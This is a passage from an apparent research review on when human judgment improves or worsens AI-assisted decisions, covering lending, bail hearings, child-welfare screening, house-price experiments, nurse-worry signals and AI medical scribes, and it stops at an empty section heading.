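The most valuable comments were about family support and the reasons for lawsuits or unusual cash flows. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of work on the family home, which was now finished. The debts were in the AI system's data, but the explanation came from the officer. Comments about a business's prospects were less useful, and their effect was no longer statistically significant when Chen and colleagues analyzed all the factors together.

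Most of the harmful factors had larger effects than the helpful ones. Sharing a home town with the borrower was associated with one percentage point less added profit, which suggests favouritism, even though it might have given the officer useful information. When an officer requested data that the AI system had already used, Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the officer distrusted the system. This is weak evidence of distrust, since an officer may also ask for a document because something in the application seems wrong.

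In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers, giving equal weight to how many loans they approved and how many of their loans defaulted. After that, comments about family support and business prospects were associated with more added profit, and the harm from home-town ties and remote areas shrank. Soft information may be worth more when officers have a reason to care whether it is right. But the harm from distrust, tiredness and pressure to catch up with colleagues grew. The company also separated its lending and sales departments around the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes.

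### What approved loans hide

Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping data on applicants it rejects, so the study has the usual problem of selective labels. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their conclusions. According to the company, officers rarely reject a loan that the AI system has approved, so in nearly all the missing cases the officer and the system agreed.

If that is right, the data contain very little about one of the main uses of soft information, spotting a bad borrower with a good file. Suppose an officer learns that the baker is about to close the shop, and refuses a loan that the AI system had approved. The officer has saved the company money, but the study would not include the case.

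Chen and colleagues also had to estimate what each loan would have earned on the AI system's terms. They assumed the borrower would have been just as likely to default and, if the limit was lower, would have used proportionally less credit. Suppose an officer lends 100,000 yuan for a year at 15%, the AI system recommended 80,000 at 18%, and the company pays 2% for its money. The officer's loan earns 13,000 yuan and the AI system's would have earned 12,800, so the officer seems to have added 200 yuan, or 0.2% of the loan. But the company could have lent the other 20,000 yuan to someone else, and a larger loan may be harder to repay.

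Differences in loan size were the main source of the differences in profit. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay, so larger loans nearly always looked more profitable. The results for comments could have the same weakness. Officers may write more to justify unusually large loans, in which case long comments would go with higher estimated profits even if their content was worthless. The study is good evidence that officers' contributions vary a great deal, but weaker evidence that those contributions raised profits overall.

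### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in what people could learn, what the model used, and what might have distorted people's decisions.

| | Trade credit | Car loans | Small businesses in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could learn outside the file | Their own dealings with the customer | Very little | What the borrower says in a 30-minute meeting |
| What the model used | Payment records from many suppliers, and other data | Standard risk factors | Over 20,000 variables |
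| What could distort human decisions | Competition for orders | Competition for loans | Approval targets, home-town ties, tiredness |
| Effect of human judgment | Fewer late payments, mostly among the least visible customers | Lower profits and more defaults | A small estimated gain, with large variation |

The car lender's model was the simplest of the three but had the clearest advantage over people, so the quality of the model does not explain the pattern. A more likely reason is that the underwriters had almost nothing to add to the file. They also had to do the whole job themselves, while people in the other two studies could start from the model's recommendation.

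People are more likely to be useful in assessing a borrower with a nearly empty credit file than one with a complicated file. A car buyer with a low credit score and large debts may be hard to assess because the file is long and full of conflicting facts, but formulas are good at weighing many recorded facts. A small company without a social media account may be hard to assess because it has hardly any recorded facts, and a supplier who has dealt with it for years can fill some of the gaps.

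In all three settings, people also had reasons to lend that were unrelated to whether the borrower would repay. A lender can reduce this problem without giving up soft information, for example by letting officers interview borrowers but not rewarding officers for the number of loans they approve. The Chinese company's policy change moved toward this approach.

Officers may also make better decisions when they can see the reasons for an algorithm's recommendations. Tian Lu describes a field experiment in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview from 2026. Loan evaluators who saw the main factors behind each recommendation did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than those who didn't, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. Their corrections were most useful when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. With these explanations,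 people and the algorithm together rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Lu gives no figures in the interview. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, in which evaluators decided better when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. An evaluator can notice that an algorithm's reasons contradict one another without any information from outside the file, so some of the value of human review does not depend on soft information.

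The car loan experiment began in 2013 and the slider experiment in 2018, so both tested models that are now old. Newer models can use more kinds of data, including officers' written notes. This could reduce the advantage people had with the least visible companies, but only if somebody has recorded what the officers know.

### Lending during the pandemic

In 2020 many lenders let borrowers pause their payments, often without recording the missed payments as late. Unemployment rose sharply, but recorded defaults did not rise as they had in earlier recessions.

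Suppose a bank's model adds 0.5 percentage points to its forecast of the yearly default rate for each percentage point that unemployment rises. Unemployment rises from 4% to 10%, so the forecast rises from 2% to 5%, but payment holidays and government support keep recorded defaults at 1.5%. If the bank retrains the model on the new data, the model may predict fewer defaults when unemployment rises, and its forecasts could be far too low once the payment holidays end. Credit scores become misleading straight away, because a borrower who has lost a job and paused payments can have the same clean record as one who is still paying.

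Bank staff knew about the payment holidays and could see which industries were closing. Many banks therefore used expert judgment to change their models' loss forecasts, which is called a *post-model adjustment* or *overlay*. It is hard to tell whether such an adjustment was a good one. Suppose the bank's experts in the example lower the forecast from 5% to 3%. Their forecast is closer than the model's to the true figure of 1.5%, but perhaps only because the government extended its support, which they could not have known it would do. All the bank's borrowers went through the same pandemic, so even a million loans provide little more than one test of the experts' judgment. It would take many crises to collect the record Meehl wanted of how often experts are right when they depart from a formula.

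Decisions about individual loans are easier to compare. Khoei studied 179,968 car loans that the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen made between 2018 and 2022. The share of loans that a system approved without human review jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan, for example, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below such a threshold are otherwise similar, so a difference in their default rates may come from how the lender made the decision.

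Before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human decisions. Among loans made after it began, those approved automatically were more likely to default than those approved by people, by 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 points within two years and 14.3 points within three.

The last figure, 14.3 percentage points, is very large compared with the sample's average three-year default rate of 2.7%. It applies only to the few borrowers whose applications would have gone to a person just below the threshold and to the system just above it. During the pandemic, crossing a threshold raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 5.5 percentage points, so an effect of 14.3 points on those borrowers corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.8 points between everyone just above the threshold and everyone just below it. The method in effect multiplies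 that difference, and any error in it, by about 18, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

Khoei found that human underwriters approved smaller and shorter loans than the automated systems did once the pandemic began. Khoei suggests that they expected layoffs in certain industries and distrusted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated, but the data do not include their reasons. They may just have become more cautious with everyone, which would not require special knowledge about individual borrowers. A lender could have achieved much the same by tightening the limits in its automated system. The automated loans also had higher interest rates, which may have caused some of their additional defaults.

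A comparison between lenders had a similar result. After the pandemic began, defaults rose more at fully automated lenders than at those that also used human underwriters, mainly among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. The lenders with underwriters sent them only slightly more applications than before. Khoei attributes this to underwriters already being busy and lenders being unable to hire others quickly. A lender that wants human judgment in the next crisis may therefore have to keep underwriters on staff in normal years, when a simple formula may do most of their work better.

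## Why human knowledge often fails to improve the joint decision

Someone who knows a fact that a model lacks should be able to improve on its recommendation. Hemmer and colleagues tested this with house prices. They trained a model to predict a house's price from its street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asked 101 people online to estimate the prices of 15 houses. About half also saw a photograph of each house, which they knew the model did not have. Participants first made their own estimate, then saw the model's prediction and a range showing how uncertain it was, and then gave a final estimate.

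| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the model's advice | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People who had the model's advice but not the photograph beat the model by so little that the difference could have been chance. Those who also had the photograph did clearly better than either the model or people alone, which is called *complementarity*. This was possible because people judged some houses more accurately than the model did, even though the model was more accurate on average.

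Choosing the better of the two estimates for every house would have cut the model's average error by $61,970. The participants with photographs achieved 45% of that reduction, or $27,860, but lost a net $12,789 of it by moving away from the model's prediction when the prediction was closer to the truth.

The model in this experiment could not process images, but a current model could use the photograph along with the other facts. The result is good evidence that having information a model lacks can help people improve on its advice, though photographs of houses may no longer be information that only people can use.

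### How people lose their advantage

Giving useful knowledge the same weight in every case can waste it. Suppose a model's estimates are $40,000 too high for each of nine ordinary houses and $400,000 too high for a tenth, which has fire damage that only the photograph shows. A person's estimates are $140,000 too high for each ordinary house but only $50,000 too high for the damaged one.

| Final estimate | Error on each ordinary house | Error on the damaged house | Average error |
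|---|---|---|---|
| Always the model's | $40,000 | $400,000 | $76,000 |
| Always halfway between the two | $90,000 | $225,000 | $103,500 |
| The person's for the damaged house, the model's for the rest | $40,000 | $50,000 | $41,000 |

The person knows something very valuable about one house, but always meeting the model halfway is worse than ignoring that knowledge completely.

People can also count the same information twice. In the blood thinner example, learning that a patient took the drug raised the risk of bleeding from 10% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 13.5. The model that also used irregular heartbeats estimated a 28% risk for patients who had them. A doctor who multiplies the odds for a 28% risk by 13.5 gets a risk of 84%, although the true risk is still 60%. The 28% already includes part of the drug's effect, because many of these patients take it. The radiologists in the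 Stanford experiment made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading as independent of their own.

To avoid this, the doctor would have to know that the model uses the heartbeat diagnosis and what that diagnosis reveals about medication. People who work with such systems often don't even know what information the model uses. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with staff at a child-abuse hotline who were unsure which information their risk model had.

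### Judges who overrule a risk score

The best evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges also knew things the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges and the defendant's mental health. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

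A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court, even if the judge predicts perfectly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. As in the New York studies, they used more lenient judges' cases to help estimate the missing outcomes for people in jail.

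On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Like the Chinese loan officers, the judges varied too much for the average to describe them all.

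The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the recorded facts in much the same way. To test whether they used other information differently, Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The good judges did better than the model's imitation of them, so they must have been using something useful that it lacked. The bad judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, because whatever they added to their usual way of reading the file was mostly noise.

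The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to better predictors. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable benefit. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the good judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether defendants could afford bail.

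These explanations are less certain than the overall result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, puts the sample at 62 judges, so the best 10% are only about six people. The good judges had about as many years of experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This gives a court little basis for deciding in advance whose overrides to allow. A record of each judge's overrides, as Meehl proposed for experts in general, would be more useful.

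Managers who often overrode a hiring test also ended up with worse employees, according to a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that Angelova and colleagues cite.

### Staff who resisted faulty scores

A fault in the software that scores child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people notice when a model is wrong. Since August 2016, hotline workers there have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call about possible abuse or neglect. They need a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate the highest-risk cases.

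For some time, database searches sometimes returned zeros for model inputs whose true values were higher, so some of the scores on the workers' screens were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been. They found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

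If the system counted no previous reports about a family that had five, the worker might hear about them from the caller or see them in the county's records. The study therefore shows that people can catch some of a model's mistakes, but the workers may have caught some of them by checking recorded facts rather than by using contextual information. It also doesn't show that the workers would improve on a correctly calculated score. Most of the errors were small, and De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the workers against the corrected score, not against what later happened to the children.

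People do not always catch such errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system despite available signs that it is wrong, and time pressure and complex tasks may make it worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to ignore a good system after seeing it make a mistake. Encouraging people to trust a model more may reduce aversion but increase automation bias, so general advice about trust is unlikely to solve both problems.

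### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how people and AI performed alone and together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. It also tended to do worse on decision-making tasks.

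*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger successor to Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, uses software to find and add new studies automatically. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| The combination compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
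| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 95% confidence interval for the newer figure in the bottom row (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the older figure, and the two analyses cover different sets of studies, so the comparison doesn't show that teamwork has got worse.

The most important factor in the 2024 analysis was whether the human or the AI performed better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI combinations outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person who is usually less accurate than a model has to be very selective about when to disagree with it. As models improve, people will probably be in this position on more tasks.

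The results behind these averages vary widely. By a standard measure, about 98% of the variation between results in the 2024 analysis reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Most of the AI systems were classifiers that predate today's language models. The house-price experiment is one of the exceptions to the average, since people working with the model did better than the model alone, even though the model alone did better than people alone.

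*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the poor average result arises because researchers have paid too little attention to whether people can learn. This is plausible, because people who never find out the right answer can't learn when their own judgment is better than the model's. In the house-price experiment, participants learned the true price of only two practice houses. But bail judges and doctors often get little feedback too, so experiments without it may be realistic.

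The problem persists with newer models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared human experts and language models at predicting the success of new ventures. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did at least as well alone as any combination of a person's predictions with a model's, whether by averaging or another method. But the experts and models made their predictions separately, so the study doesn't show whether exchanging information would have helped.

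Even when a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone, combining them may not be worth the extra work. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that the usual definition of complementarity ignores the size of the gain and how much extra work it takes. The definition also requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor cannot use past success to decide whether to override the model for the current patient.

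### When a team can beat its better member

How much a person and a model can gain from working together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose they each judge the same 25 cases. The model gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but they are both wrong on only 5. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would make 5 mistakes. If the person had instead been wrong on all 13 cases that the model got wrong, choosing between them could never do better than the model.

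Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to turn this into an exact limit. They measure the overlap by the correlation between the two members' errors, *ρ*, which is 0 if one member's errors reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err together. Their main theorem says that a team can beat its better member only if

*ρ* < *ρ*\*

where the threshold *ρ*\* depends on how accurate the members are. If both have the same accuracy and it is only slightly better than chance, the threshold is about equal to that accuracy. The theorem covers any rule that combines two answers using how confident each side is.

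The paper gives the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, it concludes that they probably cannot gain from combining their answers. They can gain if their expertise differs and the correlation is 0.40. Consistent with this, among 4,000 pairs of people and AI models that classified images, pairs with an error correlation below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points in accuracy on average, while those above it gained 0.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

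The claim that no gain is possible above the threshold seems too strong, however. Suppose the strength of each radiologist's evidence follows a bell curve, as the paper assumes, and the two curves have a joint normal distribution. Adding up the two radiologists' evidence then gives an accuracy of

Φ(0.674 × √(2 / (1 + *r*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *r* is the correlation between the strengths of their evidence. Error correlations of 0.40 and 0.80 correspond to values of *r* of about 0.62 and 0.96. The pair would be right about 77.3% of the time in the first case and 75.2% in the second, compared with 75% for each radiologist alone. The gain becomes very small when errors overlap heavily, but it doesn't vanish. A hospital would still be unlikely to pay a second radiologist for 0.2 percentage points.

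Contextual information is valuable to a human-AI team partly because it makes people's errors different from the model's. Developers can also reduce the overlap in errors by changing how they train the model. In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues had 144 people classify 15 distorted images with advice from one of two models. Each model got 4 of the 15 wrong, but the researchers had trained one of them to do well on images that people find hard. People were wrong about 30% of the time alone, 24.7% with the ordinary model's advice, and 14.6% with the specially trained model's advice.

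The more helpful model had a higher error rate on the full set of test images, 34% compared with 27% for the ordinary model. Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 images so that the two models were equally accurate on them but made different mistakes, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Still, a hospital that plans to keep its radiologists should not assume that the most accurate model will help them most.

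The limit that Guo, Wu and Yiu propose does not apply when people and models exchange information and reach a new answer. For example, a radiologist and a model might both miss a rib fracture at first, but if the radiologist tells the model that the patient fell from a ladder, the model may reassess the rib.

### Telling people what the model lacks

If people don't know which facts a model has used, an obvious remedy is to tell them. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 664 people who estimated house prices. Everyone saw a model's prediction and eight facts about each house. The model lacked three of these facts: the number of full bathrooms, the quality of the materials and the type of heating.

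Some participants were told nothing about this, some got one message about it at the start, and others got the message and also saw the three missing facts highlighted for every house. They practised on 12 houses, learning the true price each time, and then estimated the prices of 12 more without feedback.

| What participants were told | Average improvement on the model's error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $17,466 |
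| One message at the start | $15,560 |
| A message at the start and a reminder for every house | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model, but neither kind of message made people significantly more accurate than no message. With the messages, experienced house hunters, some of whom otherwise ignored the model, relied more on a combination of its prediction and the missing facts. Among less experienced people, the single message increased errors. They may have realised they should adjust the prediction but not known how.

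A list of the facts a model lacks doesn't show which ones justify adjusting its prediction. By itself, the type of heating was one of the best predictors of price in the full dataset, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than 1 percentage point because the other features already contained most of the same information. Adding the quality of the materials improved accuracy by about 6 points.

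The messages may have had little effect because the task was easy to learn. Participants had only eight facts to consider and saw the true price after each practice house, so even those who received no message worked out that bathrooms and materials mattered. A hotline worker who has hundreds of recorded facts and gets little feedback might benefit more from reminders, but this experiment cannot show that.

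In the house-price experiment with two disguised features, Guo and colleagues instead highlighted information that the model had and people lacked. Some participants saw an ordinary explanation listing how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the predicted price, while others saw the same list with the highlights.

When the model had plenty of such information, its prediction alone reduced people's errors by 5.96 percentage points. Adding the ordinary explanation made no real difference (5.88 points), but with the highlights the reduction was 6.94 points. The highlights may have worked because they showed people when to move their estimates closer to the model's. However, the researchers had created the gap in people's knowledge themselves. They also needed people's earlier estimates to calculate what to highlight, and a hospital may not have recorded what its doctors thought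 before they saw a model's advice.

### Showing facts instead of a recommendation

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose that an algorithm should sometimes select a few important facts about each case and leave the conclusion to the person, rather than give a recommendation. If a patient's record had 300 items, the algorithm might show the doctor the five most unusual ones. The doctor could then check them and add whatever the patient had said, without having to guess what a risk score was based on.

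Which facts an algorithm should show people depends on how they interpret the selection. Suppose an algorithm highlights surprising facts about job applicants and does not mention one applicant's grades. A *sophisticated* manager will conclude that the grades are probably ordinary, while a *naive* one will learn nothing from the omission. Guo and Spiess show that the best selection for sophisticated people can be too hard to compute, and that it can badly mislead naive people. They recommend designing for naive people, which is much easier and still works reasonably well if some users are sophisticated.

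In a simulation with about 1,500 homes in Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home more than halved the simulated person's loss compared with always showing the same ten. It was even better than showing all 43 facts. Leaving facts out can help because a true fact can mislead. If a cheap house has a large garden, mentioning the garden will make people overestimate its price.

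However, the algorithm needs a good estimate of the price to detect that the garden is misleading. It appears to have had the actual price in the simulation, but a real system would have to predict it. The method also relies on people to combine the facts, which formulas have usually done better in comparisons since Meehl's time. The study had no human participants, so it is unclear whether the benefit of adding contextual information would make up for this.

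Some evidence supports a less radical change. Guo and Spiess cite a 2025 study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, which found that people with information of their own are less likely to weight an algorithm's advice naively if they are told which features it uses. This result is more encouraging than that of Holstein and colleagues, but both may be right if the benefit depends on how easily people can find out for themselves what a model is missing.

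### Admissions officers who barely responded to a score

In all these designs, the information has to change what people do. Lee and colleagues tested whether a score affected real decisions at a highly selective US university. During the 2022 admissions cycle, officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the applicant was to be admitted, based on past decisions. The officers also considered recommendation letters and the university's priorities, which the score did not take into account.

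The researchers had trained two models with the same features and method, one on one year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants, with an average gap of about two points. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly lie between −0.2 and +1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so a higher score could still improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

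Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but the officers may have been relying on the same grades and activities as the models rather than on the scores. The bail judges whom Albright studied did respond to recommendations, which may have shielded them from blame. But the admissions score was only a guide to which applications deserved attention, and officers could ignore it without justifying themselves.

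There is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers used their additional knowledge well. Their independence protected applicants from the effects of an arbitrary choice between two similar models. But if officers respond so little to a score, a more accurate score may not change their decisions much either.

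## Turning unrecorded knowledge into data

People are often bad at combining their own knowledge with a model's advice, so an organisation can try giving that knowledge to the model instead. It can ask experts for a judgment, infer their worries from what they do, record their conversations, or have language models read their notes.

### Asking for an adjustment

The most direct method is to ask an expert about each case and give the answer to the model as another feature. With enough past answers and outcomes, the model can learn how much weight to give the expert's answers.

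In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) argue that it matters what experts are asked. They propose asking how much the model's prediction should be adjusted to account for information that the expert has and the model does not use, rather than the usual question of what the expert predicts.

Suppose a model predicts how long operations will take, and the surgeon knows facts that are not in the records, such as that a trainee will do part of the work. These facts typically change the duration by 20 minutes, and the surgeon estimates their effect with a typical error of 10 minutes. When the surgeon predicts the whole duration, they also misjudge the effect of the recorded facts by about 30 minutes, while the model predicts that effect perfectly. If the errors are independent and nothing else affects the duration, the results are as follows.

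| What the hospital uses | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's full prediction alone | 32 minutes |
| Model alone | 20 minutes |
| Model with the surgeon's full prediction | 17 minutes |
| Model with the surgeon's adjustment | 9 minutes |

The model can subtract its own prediction from the surgeon's, but what remains mixes the private facts with the surgeon's mistakes about the recorded ones. If the private facts have a variance of *σ*² and the errors in the surgeon's answer have a variance of *τ*², the best combination leaves an error variance of

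*σ*² × *τ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²)

Here *σ*² is 400. For the full prediction *τ*² is 30² + 10² = 1,000, and for the adjustment it is only 100.

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with people's random errors about the recorded facts and shrinks with their random errors about the private facts. The advantage disappears if people are perfectly consistent. The paper's experiments supported these predictions, but the participants were students and online workers, not experts.

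The method also requires experts to know what information the model already uses. A surgeon who adds 15 minutes to the model's estimate because the patient is obese counts the same fact twice if the model already uses the patient's weight. Staff at the child-abuse hotline were unsure what information their model had. Experts may also have reasons to distort their answers, as a loan officer who is paid for approvals does.

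### Nurses' worry as a signal

Nurses may notice that a patient looks paler or slightly confused before any vital sign changes. They often add a comment to the record, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that other staff rarely view these comments. A system called CONCERN therefore looks for signs of worry in how nurses work.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses how often and when nurses record vital signs, give drugs prescribed "as needed", withhold drugs and write notes, as well as what the notes say. A simple statistical model combines the past 12 hours of this activity into a green, yellow or red mark next to the patient's name. The designers aimed to mark 2–3% of patients red and 20–25% yellow, so that staff would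 not learn to ignore the colours. In earlier tests on past data, the system was about as accurate as a widely used score based on vital signs, but warned 42 hours sooner.

A year-long trial then randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to use CONCERN or continue as usual. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu, who summarised the trial for JournalFeed, reports that it covered 60,893 hospital stays and that the adjusted risk of death was 36% lower in the CONCERN units, with a plausible range of 22% to 47%.

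Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that patients went home more than half a day sooner on average and had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. One would expect more of these transfers if doctors acted earlier, so a hospital needs enough intensive care beds to benefit.

This trial is the best evidence that turning people's unrecorded knowledge into data can improve outcomes. It cannot show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' knowledge, because any coloured mark might prompt a doctor to look at a patient again. But warning systems based on vital signs have had mixed results, so a prompt alone probably doesn't explain such a large effect.

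Epic's sepsis model also picked up clinicians' actions, which made it look better at early detection than it was. CONCERN uses those actions on purpose, to pass one person's suspicion on to colleagues who don't share it. CONCERN therefore depends on nurses continuing to watch patients closely.

The data also depends on how nurses keep records. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, the nurse researcher says that charting habits differ between hospitals, units and individual nurses. On a hectic shift with very sick patients, nurses may enter vital signs long after taking them. Gleason adds that the worry may have started with someone else, such as a relative who ran out to fetch the nurse.

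Such a system could classify a patient as safe if nobody checks on them. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* raises a similar concern that its own model might miss risk in patients with fragmented care or incomplete records.

Hospitals can also ask about worry directly. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* describes a Dutch score that records signs of nurses' worry and has helped identify patients at risk of critical illness. In the United Kingdom, Martha's Rule lets anyone who is worried, including a relative, request an urgent clinical review without involving a model. It followed the death from sepsis of a 13-year-old girl whose family's concerns were not acted on.

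### Recording the consultation

Many doctors now use *AI scribes*, which record and transcribe a consultation, then draft a note for the doctor to correct. They are mainly meant to save time, and the savings so far are modest. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 US doctors, one scribe cut time spent on notes by 9.5% and another had no significant effect. Doctors in the trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports a saving of 16 minutes a day in a non-randomised study across five US hospitals. A second randomised trial, described in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, found a saving of about 22 minutes a day with no loss of note quality.

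Scribes could help models by recording what patients say with almost no effort from doctors, but it is unclear whether their notes contain more contextual information. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon et al., 2026) compared notes from 535 consultations with 12 Dutch family doctors before and after they began using a scribe. The new notes listed 18% more items about the treatment plan but 20% fewer symptoms. Items about context rose by 3%, which could easily be chance, though an analysis limited to consultations that followed the study's protocol did find an increase.

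Scribes also leave out things people said aloud. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two products on re-enactments of 11 real consultations. Of the 44 draft notes, 31 contained errors, and 88 of the 127 errors were omissions. Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong and the doctor has to remember what is missing.

In a 2026 study by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the clinicians' notes scored higher in every case. For a patient with back pain, the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' notes scored 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Some of the recordings were difficult, and NEJM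 Journal Watch mentions accents, background noise and, in one visit, masks. Since the clinicians heard the same recordings, the gap is a capability asymmetry, which better scribes could close.

Even a better ambient scribe could not recover information that was never audible. If a patient points to the lower right of the abdomen and says "it hurts here", the recording doesn't show where. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, and 14 described omissions of this kind. Almost all the Dutch doctors had to type in the physical examination themselves.

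Doctors can fill some of these gaps by speaking their findings aloud. A doctor quoted in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* found this "a little bit awkward", but 10 of the Toronto doctors said that explaining their thinking aloud helped patients understand. A camera could show where the patient pointed but not how firm the abdomen felt.

### Language models as readers and interviewers

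A hospital or bank may have years of written comments that its older models did not use. A language model can turn remarks such as "stopped taking insulin because of the cost" into features, or use the whole text to make a prediction. CONCERN uses some of what nurses write, and the study of Chinese loan officers used a language model to sort the officers' comments by topic. Neither study measured how much the text alone improved decisions.

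Free text also contains the writer's opinions. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* cites research in which nurses' visits averaged 46 minutes when the patient's record contained stigmatising language and 70 minutes when it did not. The language may not have caused the shorter visits, but a model trained on such notes could treat a nurse's dislike of a patient as a fact about the patient's health.

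Experts' general standards may be easier to capture than their knowledge of individual cases. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed experts about specific AI-generated answers, asking which details had influenced them and what would have changed their minds. The researchers turned the recurring reasons into written standards, had other experts label examples, and adjusted a language model to match those labels. They tested the method on AI reporting of the news, where the model's judgments of neutrality had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect match scores 1.

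This makes some tacit knowledge usable without the expert present. It would not give a model facts about a particular patient, such as that he fell from a ladder. People conducted the interviews, so the result also doesn't show how well a language model would draw such knowledge out of an expert or a patient.

### A longer list or better questions

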